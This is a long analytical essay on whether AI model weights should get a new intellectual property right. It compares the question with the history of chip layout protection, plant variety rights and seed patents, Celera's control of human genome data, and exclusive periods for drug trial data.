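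Direct copying became impractical as chips became more complex. A layout has to suit the factory that will make the chip, and manufacturers' processes differed more as components shrank. AMD had already run into this problem in the 1980s, when its production engineers had the designer remove angled sections like those in Brooktree's cell because AMD's process could not handle them. Design software also made it easier to produce a new layout for the same function. A copyist who had to rework most of a layout saved little by starting from someone else's, and might finish after the original chip was out of date.

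Hsieh argues that the threat was exaggerated to begin with, partly because of American rivalry with Japan in electronics. He still thinks companies should use the Act more, since registration is much cheaper and faster than a patent. They haven't done so for decades, which suggests that they don't find the protection worth even a small fee.

AI developers might have more use for such a right than chip makers did, because weights lack the technical obstacle that protected chips from copying. Birch can run Alder's file on any suitable hardware without redesigning anything. But developers can keep their weights secret, which chip makers could not do with their layouts, so developers could still have little use for the right unless weights leak or a developer releases them.

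### Patents as bargaining tools

While registrations of layouts dwindled, chip companies rushed to obtain patents. Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ham Ziedonis (2001), in *The Patent Paradox Revisited*, interviewed people in the industry and studied the patents of 95 American semiconductor firms from 1979 to 1995. Surveys had found that such firms relied mainly on secrecy and being early to market to profit from their research, and ranked patents near the bottom of the ways to do so. Yet the number of patents they obtained per research dollar roughly doubled in the decade after 1982, when Congress created a specialised appeals court that strengthened patent rights.

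Hall and Ziedonis explain this by the risk of being sued. A modern chip may use hundreds of patented inventions, and a company that has built an expensive factory can lose a great deal if a court orders it to stop production. Firms with large investments in factories therefore patented most aggressively, collecting patents to trade with rivals so that each could use the other's inventions. Stronger patents also helped specialised design companies without factories enter the industry, partly by making it easier to attract investors.

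A larger prize makes firms finish sooner in the race for products described earlier. Firms can also race for rights, filing more claims because their rivals are filing more, and this may not bring the next product any earlier. The legal work costs money, can take up engineers' time, and can put a newcomer with no rights to trade at a disadvantage.

The layout right never led to a similar race, probably because it prohibits only copying. A company that designs its own layout does not infringe anyone else's right, whereas it can infringe a patent without knowing that the patent exists. A narrow right in weights would work like the layout right, but a broad one could work more like a patent, because a developer might be unable to prove that it had trained its model independently. Large developers would then have reason to register every version of every model and license them to each other,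 while a new company with no models to offer in exchange would have to pay. Such a right could increase concentration in the industry without speeding up development of the next model.

### How the right spread

Protecting chips through copyright could have obliged the United States, under the copyright treaty it then belonged to, to protect Japanese, West German and Soviet layouts while getting nothing in return. A separate right let Congress set conditions for protecting foreign layouts. Foreign owners could qualify by selling a chip in the United States before selling it anywhere else. Otherwise they generally needed a treaty, or a presidential proclamation that their own country protected American layouts on similar terms. Until 1995 the Secretary of Commerce could also grant temporary protection to companies from countries that were making good progress toward such a law, if the companies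 were not engaged in piracy.

Other countries quickly followed the United States in protecting chip layouts. Japan passed its own law in May 1985, about six months after the American one, and the European Community told its member states to do the same in December 1986. In 1995 the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum intellectual property standards for members of the World Trade Organization, required all of them to protect chip layouts. Most of the countries that might have served as a comparison had already adopted the right by the late 1980s, which is one reason nobody can say with much confidence whether it increased investment in chips.

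The EU's database right, with its rule favouring European makers, put similar pressure on the United States without success. Japan had stronger reasons to give way, because its companies sold large numbers of chips in America and had layouts of their own to protect, and the right left them free to reverse engineer. A country whose developers mostly build on foreign models would gain little from protection abroad and could lose cheap access to those models at home. Such a country would have less to lose from a narrow right with a generous exception for study than from one that covered distillation.

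The first country to adopt a right in weights would also have more trouble enforcing it at the border. American customs officers can seize pirated chips, but Birch could run a leaked model on servers abroad and sell access over the internet without shipping anything. Until other countries adopted the same right, Alder would be protected mainly against copyists with staff or assets at home. Domestic companies might then have to pay for licences while foreign rivals used the same weights for free. The first country would therefore have a strong reason to seek reciprocity, and a large home market would help it succeed.

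Reciprocity also makes a right hard to withdraw. Members of the World Trade Organization must still protect chip layouts, even though the American register now receives only a few each year. If many countries agreed to protect weights and the right then turned out to slow research, no single government could easily repeal it.

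## Plant variety rights

Seeds resemble model weights more closely than chip layouts do, because seeds copy themselves. A breeder may spend years developing a better wheat, but a farmer who buys one bag can save part of the harvest and plant it the next year. A rival seed company can do the same and sell the seed. Breeders also use successful varieties to develop new ones, much as developers build new models by fine-tuning open-weight ones.

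*Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2026) explains why some crops are easier to copy than others. A wheat flower has both male and female parts, so the plant fertilises itself and its offspring are almost identical to it. Corn has separate male and female flowers, which makes it easy for a breeder to cross two inbred lines into a high-yielding hybrid. Seed saved from the hybrid grows into an uneven and less productive crop, and nobody can recreate the hybrid without the parent lines, which the breeder keeps. In 1982, American farmers planted saved seed on more than 90 percent of wheat land but only 5 percent of corn land.

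A model offered only through a paid service is like hybrid corn, because customers can use it but can't reproduce it directly. An open-weight model is like wheat, because anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, much as farmers can save wheat seed and replant it.

### Conditions, term and exemptions

In 1930 Congress allowed breeders to patent plants grown from cuttings or grafts, such as roses. The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 created a separate right for crops grown from seed, including wheat, soybeans and cotton. Many other countries have similar laws based on UPOV, an international convention that several European governments signed in 1961.

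A breeder gets a certificate by showing that a variety is new to the market, distinct from every known variety, uniform from plant to plant and stable from one generation to the next. Alston and Venner (2000), in *The Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act*, note that the variety need not be inventive or even useful. The breeder doesn't have to prove any particular investment either. Protection now lasts 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines, which are also the minimum terms under the 1991 revision of the UPOV Convention.

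The breeder's exemption lets anyone use a protected variety to develop another and, in most cases, sell the new one without permission. US patent law has no such exemption, and even research on a patented plant requires the owner's consent. The farmer's exemption lets growers replant seed from their own harvest. Until 1994, American farmers could also sell some of that seed to other farmers.

The Act requires little disclosure in return for protection. Applicants must describe a variety's ancestry only "when known", and Alston and Venner found that a public database listed the pedigrees of many protected wheats as "Bulk selection from unpublished crosses". The IPKat's *US DOJ flags competition law concerns in Corteva v. Inari* notes that applicants usually must also deposit seed, but the government generally doesn't release it until the certificate expires.

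### Essentially derived varieties

Breeders could easily make a variety distinct. Alston and Venner report that a single soybean genotype with an unusual leaf shape appeared under 30 different names in Iowa's public trials in 1994. Another soybean apparently earned a certificate because its flowers were a different colour. Near copies like these soon eroded the profit from a good variety. A narrow right in model weights would have the same weakness if every altered file counted as new.

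UPOV's members agreed on a rule against near copies in 1991, and the United States adopted it in 1994. Suppose a breeder wants to make a protected wheat called A resistant to rust, a fungal disease. She crosses A with a resistant variety called B, then repeatedly crosses the offspring with A, keeping the plants that resist rust. Half of the first generation's genes come from B, and each further cross with A halves that share on average. After five further crosses, about 98 percent of the genes come from A.

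Her new wheat is distinct from A and can get its own certificate. It is still "essentially derived" from A if it comes predominantly from A and keeps A's essential characteristics, apart from the differences her breeding introduced. It meets both conditions, so she may develop it freely but needs permission from A's owner to sell it. If she had crossed A with B only once and selected among the offspring, neither parent would normally predominate, and she would need no permission.

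The rule also limits how many owners can demand payment. If somebody adapts the rust-resistant wheat again, only the owner of A can claim the new variety as essentially derived, because the rust-resistant wheat was itself derived from A. A right in weights could include the same limit. A company that fine-tuned an already fine-tuned model would then need permission only from the original developer.

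| Condition | Rust-resistant wheat | Typical fine-tuned model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes predominantly from the original | Yes, about 98 percent of its genes | Yes, training began from the original weights | Probably not, since it takes no weights |
| Is clearly distinguishable | Yes, it resists rust | Usually, by its behaviour | Yes |
| Keeps the essential characteristics | Yes | Usually | Partly |
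| Needs the original owner's permission for sale | Yes | Usually | Probably not |

The comparison fails for distillation because models can behave alike without sharing any weights. In plants, genes largely determine characteristics, so close relatives usually have similar traits. Suppose Cedar trains a model from random weights on 10 trillion words of text, of which 50 billion are answers from Alder's model. That is only half a percent of the text, so Cedar's model hardly seems to come predominantly from Alder's, but those answers might account for most of its skill at mathematics. A laboratory can estimate a wheat's ancestry from its DNA, but no equally reliable test can measure how much of a model's ability came from a particular teacher model.

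Conversely, a model's essential characteristics could change while most of its weights stayed close to the originals. For example, a company might train Alder's open weights further until the model designs proteins instead of answering questions. The company would probably not need permission, even though it had avoided the cost of Alder's original training run.

A legislature could rewrite the rule to cover models that get most of their abilities from another model's answers. Cedar could then avoid the rule by collecting answers from five developers so that no one developer's answers predominated, much as a breeder can cross several varieties. Even for plants, Alston and Venner found the concept of essential derivation unclear several years after the United States adopted it.

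### Did protection lead to better crops?

Alston and Venner studied the 1970 Act's effects on wheat. They modelled a breeder who collects royalties on only part of the seed that farmers plant, and predicted that stronger protection would increase research spending, quality and royalties. They then examined breeders' spending and royalties, and used statistical models to test whether the Act affected yields in farmers' fields and experimental plots.

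Private investment in wheat breeding did not appear to rise after the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970, and the Act did not increase experimental or commercial wheat yields. Public spending on wheat breeding rose, apparently in part because of the Act. The share of American wheat land planted with private varieties grew from 3 percent in 1970 to 30 percent in the 1990s. Alston and Venner conclude that the Act served mainly as a marketing tool. If a right in weights had the same effect, it would change which companies sold models but would not speed up the development of the next frontier model.

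Kolady and Lesser were more favourable in *But Are They Meritorious?* (2007). They used trials of soft white winter wheat in Washington State, where both public and private breeders have released protected and unprotected varieties, and found evidence that protection had contributed to genetic improvement. In the published version (2009), they argue that private varieties of this kind exist only because of the right and have higher yields.

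In this argument, every private variety is a result of the law. That is hard to reconcile with Alston and Venner's finding that private investment did not rise. Both results could still be correct, because private breeders may have improved one type of wheat in one state without noticeably affecting American wheat as a whole. Alston and Venner's study is better evidence of the total effect because it covers the whole country and measures investment directly.

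There is also little sign that the older patents on plants grown from cuttings stimulated invention. Moscona cites a 2011 study of American roses by Petra Moser and Paul Rhode, who argue that the 1930 law had a limited effect on innovation. Roses are easy to copy from cuttings, so their breeders might have been expected to benefit from protection.

Stronger rights had a much larger effect. In 1985 the US patent office decided that seeds and plants qualified for utility patents, the ordinary kind that protects machines and drugs. These patents have no breeder's or farmer's exemption. Moscona compares crops that are hard to hybridise, such as wheat and beans, with crops like corn that already had natural protection. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1985. Over the next ten years, the number of new varieties rose by 119 percent in the first group relative to the second, and yields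 rose by 11 percent. If some breeders moved from one group to the other, the relative increase in varieties would overstate the total increase.

Moscona also measured how share prices responded when companies obtained protection, and found that variety certificates had no detectable effect. A utility patent on a crop that is hard to hybridise raised the company's daily return by about 0.6 percentage points in the two days after the grant, compared with less than 0.1 points for crops that are easy to hybridise. Patents therefore raised returns most where companies had no other way to stop copying.

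Patents did not slow plant breeding in the first ten years. Bessen and Maskin's theory of cumulative innovation might have predicted that they would, because breeding depends on earlier varieties as much as software depends on earlier programs. Farmers in the affected areas spent more on seed but earned higher profits, and Moscona estimates that patents had raised the value of American farmland by 7.5 percent by 2002. Large farms gained the most.

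This is the best evidence so far that a broad right can speed up development. It applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can copy, and less to models whose owners keep the weights secret. Moscona warns that patents may be unusually effective for seeds because breeders of non-hybrid crops have few alternatives. Distillation makes Alder's position somewhat more like a wheat breeder's. But Cedar gets an imperfect substitute and must pay for answers and training, whereas saved wheat seed is practically identical to the original and costs little.

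Comparisons between countries give less consistent results. Campi and Nuvolari (2014) built an index of how strongly 69 countries protected plant varieties between 1961 and 2011, and a later update extended it to 104 countries and to 2018. *The effect of intellectual property rights on agricultural productivity* uses such an index and finds that stronger protection increased cereal yields in high-income and low-income countries but had no significant effect in middle-income ones. Joining the TRIPS agreement, which requires countries to protect plant varieties, was associated with lower yields. Governments often change farm policy and trade rules at the same time as plant rights, so these results are weaker evidence than Moscona's comparison of crops within one country.

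### Why a few companies dominate the seed market

Two companies control more than 70 percent of US corn and soybean seed sales, and four control nearly 94 percent of cottonseed sales, according to government figures cited in eCALS's *How everyone pays the cost for patents on seeds* (2026). The article, written by researchers who study plant breeding and seed policy, blames patents for this concentration. It argues that smaller companies and public breeders often can't afford to defend themselves when a large company asserts its patents.

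Variety rights probably played a small part. The same rights have been available for wheat and soybeans since 1970, yet public varieties were still grown on most American wheat land in the 1990s. Hybrids gave corn breeders natural protection long before the Act. The breeder's exemption also allowed newcomers to start from the best varieties on the market, which should have made entry easier. Private soybean research grew quickly after 1970, though Alston and Venner note that rising soybean prices and acreage could explain this.

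Utility patents are a more likely cause because they can stop a rival from breeding with a protected variety. But they arrived shortly before genetic engineering, which would have favoured large companies anyway. Developing an engineered trait and getting regulators to approve it are both expensive. An expert witness in a recent lawsuit described a government filing for one engineered corn that listed more than 180 plantings. A company can spread these costs over more sales if it owns popular varieties to put the trait in.

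Mergers then reduced the number of large companies. Dow and DuPont merged in 2017 and later spun off their seed and pesticide business as Corteva, while Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Sales practices may also have made it harder for smaller rivals to compete. During an investigation of the corn and soybean seed markets, Bayer removed potentially anticompetitive terms from its loyalty programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Secures Seed Tying and Loyalty Program Commitments from Bayer*.

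Nobody can say exactly how much each of these causes contributed, because patents, engineered crops and mergers affected many of the same companies within about three decades. Patents may have encouraged some of the mergers, since a company that needed a rival's patented trait could buy the rival instead of negotiating a licence. High fixed costs already concentrate frontier AI in a few companies, and a broad right in weights could similarly add to that concentration.

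Some members of Congress want to keep the variety right but end utility patents on most future seed innovations. Democrats introduced bills to do this in July 2026, according to *US Congress eyes barring seed utility patents amid industry consolidation* (Robertson, 2026). Breeders would then have to rely on the two specialised plant laws.

### Could breeders still get the material?

The breeder's exemption worked well for unpatented wheat and soybeans. A bag of seed contains everything a rival needs, and a breeder quoted by Alston and Venner said that everyone bred with the two or three most successful wheats. In one Iowa soybean trial, ten of the 18 best entries came from the same parent lines. Breeders kept access to good material, though they may have explored fewer alternatives as a result.

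The exemption helps less with hybrids, because companies sell the hybrid and keep its parents. Rivals can get the parents once their certificates expire and the government releases the deposited seed, but that takes 20 years. An exemption for weights, like the chip law's exception for study, would do little for developers who can't obtain the file.

Companies also deposit seed to meet patent law's disclosure requirement, and that seed becomes available when the patent is granted. Inari, a gene-editing startup, obtained Corteva's seeds from a depository more than 200 times. *Seed Deposits Continue to Sow Discord* (CROP Innovation & Business, 2026) reports that Corteva alleged Inari exported the seeds to Belgium, edited their genes and sought its own rights in the modified traits. Corteva sued in 2023 over its patents and variety certificates, and later over the depository's contract terms,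 which prohibited commercial use.

In August 2026, Judge John Murphy held in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc* (Murphy, 2026) that the public must be able to "read" deposited seed, meaning to learn from it whatever the patent has to disclose. The depository could still restrict commercial use and the transfer of seed to others. A jury would have to decide what Inari had done. But the companies settled during the trial, and *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* (Martin, 2026) reports that Inari agreed to destroy the deposited material and what it had developed from it.

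The distinction between reading and commercial use would be even harder to apply to model weights. A researcher who fine-tunes a deposited model to test whether it can help build weapons is studying it, while a company that fine-tunes it to make a better coding assistant is developing a product. But both may run the same software on the same file, and the company could use what it learned in its next model without selling the altered one.

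## Celera's gene data and the race to sequence the human genome

Seed patents encouraged breeders to develop new varieties but also restricted what other breeders could do with them, and crop yields reflect both effects. The two effects are easier to examine separately in the race to sequence the human genome. An exclusive right can lead somebody to produce a first result sooner, such as the sequence of a gene, but slow down later work that builds on it.

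### A company against a public project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with public and charitable money. It aimed to work out the order of the 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. In 1996 its leading scientists agreed to post new sequences online within a day, although some laboratories took months (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, *The Bermuda Triangle*, 2018).

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for much less money than the public project. The public project first mapped the genome and then sequenced it piece by piece. Celera would skip the mapping, break the whole genome into random fragments and have computers reassemble them. It planned to sell subscriptions to its data and to patent a limited number of genes.

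Some people now called for the federal government to stop funding the public project, and a congressional committee held a hearing on whether the project had become redundant. The project's leaders persuaded the committee that a private genome might end up behind a paywall. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding. The project concentrated its work in five centres, bought the same new machines as Celera, and set an earlier finishing date of 2003, with a rough draft due in 2001.

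Celera had promised to release data every three months. When the public project objected that this was too slow, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera never made the quarterly releases, but it used the public project's data in its own assembly of the genome.

Celera and the public project announced a negotiated tie at the White House in June 2000 and published their draft sequences in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

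### How Celera controlled its data, and how it lost control

Celera relied on contracts, as Alder does. Williams (2013) explains in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that anyone could view the data online or order a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise the contents. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish their findings. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

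These contracts couldn't stop the public project from sequencing the same genes. Once the project posted a gene's sequence, researchers could get it from the public database without accepting Celera's terms. When the draft genomes appeared in 2001, Celera had sequenced 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. It lost control of 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

Celera's customers had known this would happen. Venter said drug companies subscribed anyway because they "didn't want to wait for it". They were paying millions of dollars a year for a lead of two years at most.

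### What happened to research on Celera's genes

Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. She counted publications about how each gene affects observable traits, including diseases. She also recorded whether scientists had linked the gene to a trait and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. For example, scientists linked the gene RAX2 to a common cause of vision loss in older people, and several laboratories began offering a test for it.

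| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated reduction after allowing for earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Any known link to a trait, including uncertain ones | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| Well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Diagnostic test available | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The simple gap between the two groups exaggerates the effect of Celera's control. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. The last column therefore shows the gap that remains after adjusting for how many papers scientists had published about each gene before 2001, as a percentage of the average for all genes.

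Williams puts the overall reduction at 20 to 30 percent, but her estimates for individual outcomes vary more widely. When she followed the same genes over time, which removes fixed differences between them, Celera's control was associated with 45 percent fewer publications a year and a 22 percent lower chance that a gene had a known link to a trait. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed higher. If researchers had just been holding back finished papers, there would have been only a brief surge.

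Her most convincing test uses only Celera's genes. Earlier research on a gene did not predict whether the public project would sequence it in 2002 or 2003, so the delay was close to random. Genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as those released in 2002, but scientists still knew less about them several years later. The results are consistent with losing a year of research for each extra year of Celera's control, and never making it up. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant only in some years, so this estimate is less certain than the overall finding that control reduced research.

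Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. If so, total research fell by less than 20 to 30 percent, though some research probably shifted to less useful projects. Williams also cites a study of genetically engineered mice to which DuPont held rights. After those rights ended, citations to papers about the mice rose 20 to 40 percent relative to citations to papers about unaffected mice.

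### Why researchers didn't simply buy licences

If negotiating licences had taken no money or effort, Celera would have licensed every worthwhile project and taken a share of the profit. Williams suggests several reasons why this didn't happen. Celera did not know how much a customer's research would cost, the same problem that makes licensing fail in Bessen and Maskin's model. A company with an idea for a test also had to describe it to get a licence, and Celera, which was developing its own tests, could have copied the idea.

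Timing made bargaining harder. A company that asks for a licence before starting its research can threaten to walk away, but its position is weak once it has spent the money. Only 23 percent of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were agreed before the research began, and Celera's customers also seem to have negotiated mostly afterwards.

Academics officially had free access to Celera's data, but some were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have avoided Celera's genes because they hoped to turn their discoveries into products. If a property right over model weights included a research exception, it would need to be clear enough for a university scientist to rely on without asking a lawyer.

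### Why gene patents had less effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, reached a different result for patents on human genes. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with data on later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Using two methods designed to account for this, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or investment.

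Disclosure probably explains the difference. Patents are public, so a scientist could read a patented sequence without signing anything, and needed permission only for certain uses. Celera controlled access to the data itself, so a scientist who rejected its terms could not start work on a gene unless its sequence was available elsewhere.

Enforcement may matter too. Maxson Jones and colleagues note that an early patent on gene fragments caused little controversy because its owner did not enforce it against researchers. Celera's terms, by contrast, applied to every user from the start. The harm from a few patents can also be hard to see in an average that includes many patents nobody used.

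The two studies are compatible because Williams compares restricted data with data that anyone could use freely, while Sampat and Williams estimate the effect of a patent when the sequence is likely to be public either way. For weights, this suggests that a right requiring developers to publish would harm later research less than one protecting weights they kept secret. A narrow right would not by itself require publication, and most frontier developers would probably continue to offer their models only as a service.

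### Did the prospect of exclusive data speed up the sequencing?

Celera almost certainly led to an earlier rough draft of the human genome. It sequenced quickly, and the public project made a draft its priority after Celera's announcement. Much of the work remained at that point. In September 1998, public databases held 180 million letters of human DNA, about 6 percent of the total.

Celera's effect on the finished sequence is less certain. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), a press release from the US agency leading the public project, attributes the new 2003 target to a year and a half of planning, which must have begun more than a year before Celera's announcement. The agency had an obvious reason not to credit a competitor, but sequencing was also becoming cheaper, and the public project might have moved its date without Celera.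 Celera could therefore have saved at most the full two years, and probably saved less.

Exclusive data was an important reason for Celera to enter the race, since it planned to earn money from subscriptions, licences and patents. But there were other reasons, as Venter had long disagreed with the public project's methods and both sides came to use Perkin-Elmer's sequencing machines.

The public project sped up, even though it planned to give all its data away, because its leaders feared that a company would control the genome if they lost. In the race formula, the prospect of Celera's control lowered L, the value of losing, for a competitor that was not seeking a profit. A property right in model weights could similarly lead a government or charity to rush to build an open alternative to a protected model.

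To finish sooner, the public project accepted more gaps in its draft, which covered about 94 percent of the genome, and spent the next two years filling them. But an AI developer that skips safety tests to release a model sooner can't always repair any harm this causes.

### Comparing the gain with the loss

Williams's data allow a rough calculation of whether Celera's entry was good or bad overall, though she does not estimate this herself. Suppose that all genes matter equally and that each year of Celera's control over a gene delays research on it by a year. Celera controlled 1,047 genes for about a year and 635 for about two, which adds up to roughly 2,300 years of delay. That is equivalent to a delay of one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. Celera's entry would have helped research on balance if it brought the whole sequence forward by more than a month, which seems likely.

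The loss was this small because Celera controlled only 6 percent of genes, and only briefly. Had it controlled every gene for two years, its entry would have had to bring the sequence forward by more than two years to make up for the loss. The public project kept the loss down by continuing to sequence. If Congress had stopped funding the project in 1998, Celera would have faced less competition, and might have finished the draft later and kept control for longer.

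Williams also points out that a lump-sum payment might have worked better than exclusive rights to the data. A government could have bought Celera's rights and released the gene data at once. A government could likewise pay a developer to release a model's weights, but it would first have to agree on a price and decide whether the model was safe to publish.

### Which lessons apply to model weights

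Celera shows that a short lead can help pay for an expensive project even when customers know the product will soon be free. Alder is in a similar position if it can sell access to a new model for several months before others catch up. But Celera used only contracts to do this, and European database makers also relied heavily on contracts. Its success is evidence that a lead is valuable, but only weak evidence that developers need a new property right to get one.

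The obstacles to licensing would also apply to AI models, particularly for companies that want to adapt a protected model. Suppose a startup wants to fine-tune Alder's model to read medical scans. Under a broad right, it would have to explain the idea to Alder to get a license, and Alder could then build the product itself. Even a right that expired after a year or two might therefore delay useful work.

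The public project could end Celera's control of a gene by sequencing it too, because two laboratories that sequence the same gene correctly get the same answer. Independently trained models have different weights, so a public project could not free Alder's model early by training its own. A researcher who wanted to study how Alder's model worked would have to get permission or wait until the right expired.

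But a gene also has no substitute. A test for Huntington's disease requires the gene that causes it, whereas a company making a coding assistant can choose among several models. A right in weights would therefore probably reduce later work on ordinary products by less than Williams found, as long as good alternatives remained available.

Sequencing the human genome was also a single project with an end, and scientists who developed diagnostic tests were not helping to sequence the next genome. In AI, work that builds on one model often contributes to the next, so a property right that slowed such work could also slow development of the next model.

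Celera moved faster partly because its competitor made its sequences public, and Celera could use them while keeping its own data under contract. Under a broad property right in model weights, a newcomer could also protect its own model but would have less of other developers' work to use.

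## Exclusive periods for drug trial data

Celera's contracts gave its customers a lead of two years at most. Drug companies get a longer lead, and a government agency enforces it. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must submit clinical trials to a regulator to show that the medicine is safe and effective. A company that later wants to sell a generic, a cheaper copy, can usually rely on those trials instead of running its own, and show only that its product matches the original. Data exclusivity is a fixed period during which the regulator does not allow this.

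A company that pays for drug trials can get data exclusivity even without a patent. The case that this right has increased investment is stronger than for any other investment-based right already in use. In *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, Gaessler and Wagner (2022) estimated how the length of the exclusive period affects whether companies finish developing a drug.

### How the exclusive period works

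Gaessler and Wagner's 2019 working paper cites estimates that developing a drug costs $500 million to $2.6 billion. Research-based drug companies spend about 15.5 percent of their revenue on trials, tests and approval, and only 1.5 percent on basic research. A generic maker that relies on someone else's trials therefore avoids most of the cost.

Data exclusivity runs alongside patents. A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover the molecule, so ten years of testing use up half of the term. European law lets them extend the patent by up to five years, to a maximum of 15 years after approval. Data exclusivity starts at approval, so slow trials don't shorten it. The patent usually outlasts it, so data exclusivity matters most when development takes very long or the patent fails.

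| Medicine | Basic period after approval | Possible extra time |
|---|---|---|
| US, new chemical drug | 5 years | 6 months for studies in children |
| US, biologic (a drug made from living cells) | 12 years | 6 months for studies in children |
| US, new trials of an already approved ingredient | 3 years, for the change the trials supported | 6 months for studies in children |
| EU, current rules | 10 years | 1 year for an important new use |
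| EU, after the reform | 9 years | Up to 2 years if the company meets certain conditions |

Both EU periods begin with eight years in which generic makers can't use the trial data. In the remaining time, the regulator may process their applications, but the makers can't yet sell their drugs. The reform cuts this second stage from two years to one, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *EU pharma package*, and lets companies earn the lost year back. The European Parliament gave final approval in November 2026. The EU published the new law on 3 December, and it enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that most of it will apply only from December 2028.

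The reform also creates a voucher to encourage work on new antibiotics. The holder gets an extra year of market protection for a product of its choice, unless that product had annual sales above €490 million in the preceding four years, according to the Council of the EU (2025).

### Whether longer exclusivity brings more drugs to market

Gaessler and Wagner used challenges to patents at the European Patent Office as a natural experiment. If the office revokes a drug's patent during development, the company has only data exclusivity left. Suppose a company filed its patent 12 years before it expects approval. At approval, the patent would have eight years left and an extension would add five, so the company expects 13 years without generic competition. Data exclusivity provides only ten, so losing the patent would shorten that period by three years. In about 45 percent of the projects they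 studied, losing the patent would not have shortened the period at all, because data exclusivity would have lasted at least as long as the patent protection.

The working paper covers 920 drug candidates in 2,788 projects, each testing one candidate against one disease. Companies won approval in 36.5 percent of the projects whose patents survived intact, and in 29.5 percent of those where the patent office revoked or narrowed at least one.

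That comparison could mislead, because rivals may fight hardest against patents on the most promising drugs. Gaessler and Wagner therefore looked for something that affected the ruling but not the drug. Three examiners decide each challenge, and in about two thirds of cases one of them is the examiner who granted the patent. Panels that include this examiner are about 5 percentage points less likely to revoke or narrow the patent. Who sits on the panel depends mainly on which other experts are free, so it is close to random.

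Using this variation, they estimate that each lost year of exclusivity lowers a project's chance of approval by 3.5 percentage points. The average chance was 30.5 percent, so this is a relative fall of about 11 percent. A company that lost three years, as in the example, would be about 10 percentage points less likely to bring the drug to market. Gaessler and Wagner's later summary of the research puts the relative fall at about 16 percent for each lost year. Both figures are imprecise, and the margin of error in the working paper runs from almost no effect to nearly 7 percentage points.

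Even 11 percent is a strong response, because with steady sales and a 10 percent discount rate, the last of ten exclusive years supplies only about 6 percent of the period's total value. Companies may have taken the loss of a European patent as a sign that its American counterpart was weak too, and so reacted to more than one lost year in Europe. Gaessler and Wagner think their estimate is more likely to be too low, because most drugs also earn money in countries where the ruling had no direct effect.

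The effect on the total number of new drugs is probably smaller than the effect on each project. Companies with many other projects were the most likely to abandon a drug after losing exclusivity, and they could move the money and staff to something else.

Companies often also extend their exclusivity by holding several patents on one drug. Gupta (2023) finds that these patents substantially delay generics but lead to very little additional drug development. This may be because companies can't count on the later patents when they decide whether to pay for trials. Gaessler and Wagner found the clearest response when companies lost exclusivity early, with most of the spending still ahead. A right in model weights would therefore be more likely to increase investment if it covered only models trained after it became law. Covering existing models would reward developers for money they had already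 spent.

### What the exclusive period costs

Longer exclusivity also means higher prices. Palmedo (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price of Pharmaceutical Imports*, compared six countries without data exclusivity to 16 that had adopted it because of trade agreements. Between 1996 and 2014, import prices averaged 14 to 20 percent higher in the countries with data exclusivity. The laws covered only newly launched medicines, so the difference took seven years to become statistically significant. After nine years it averaged 175 to 210 percent.

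That last figure is hard to take at face value, since medicines launched within nine years are only part of what a country imports. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price per Kilogram* (Palmedo, 2021), measured prices by weight, but the average price per kilogram also rises when a country starts buying more advanced medicines. Palmedo warned that it was difficult to show that data exclusivity caused the increase. Studies of single countries also suggest that data exclusivity raises prices. One that Palmedo cites found that it delayed cheaper generics for 79 percent of medicines in Jordan.

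Exclusivity for a new use of colchicine raised the drug's price in the United States more than fiftyfold, from nine cents to $4.85 a pill, according to research covered by the review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*. Doctors had prescribed colchicine for gout for generations, and the company that received exclusivity qualified by paying for new trials. A right in weights that depended only on spending would have the same flaw, because it would protect a wasteful training run as fully as a useful one.

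### Why the right works for medicines

A generic maker has to name the original medicine in its application, and the regulator turns the application down before any pills are sold. The company that ran the trials therefore doesn't have to look for copies or sue anyone.

*Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) studies new uses for drugs that US regulators first approved between 1985 and 2014. A company can patent a new use for an old drug, but once generics are on sale, doctors can prescribe them for that use without paying the company that proved it works. For example, generic versions of the diabetes drug metformin arrived in 2002, and researchers later found signs that the drug might prevent or treat cancer. A company could probably have patented that use, but none would pay for the large trial needed to find out whether it works.

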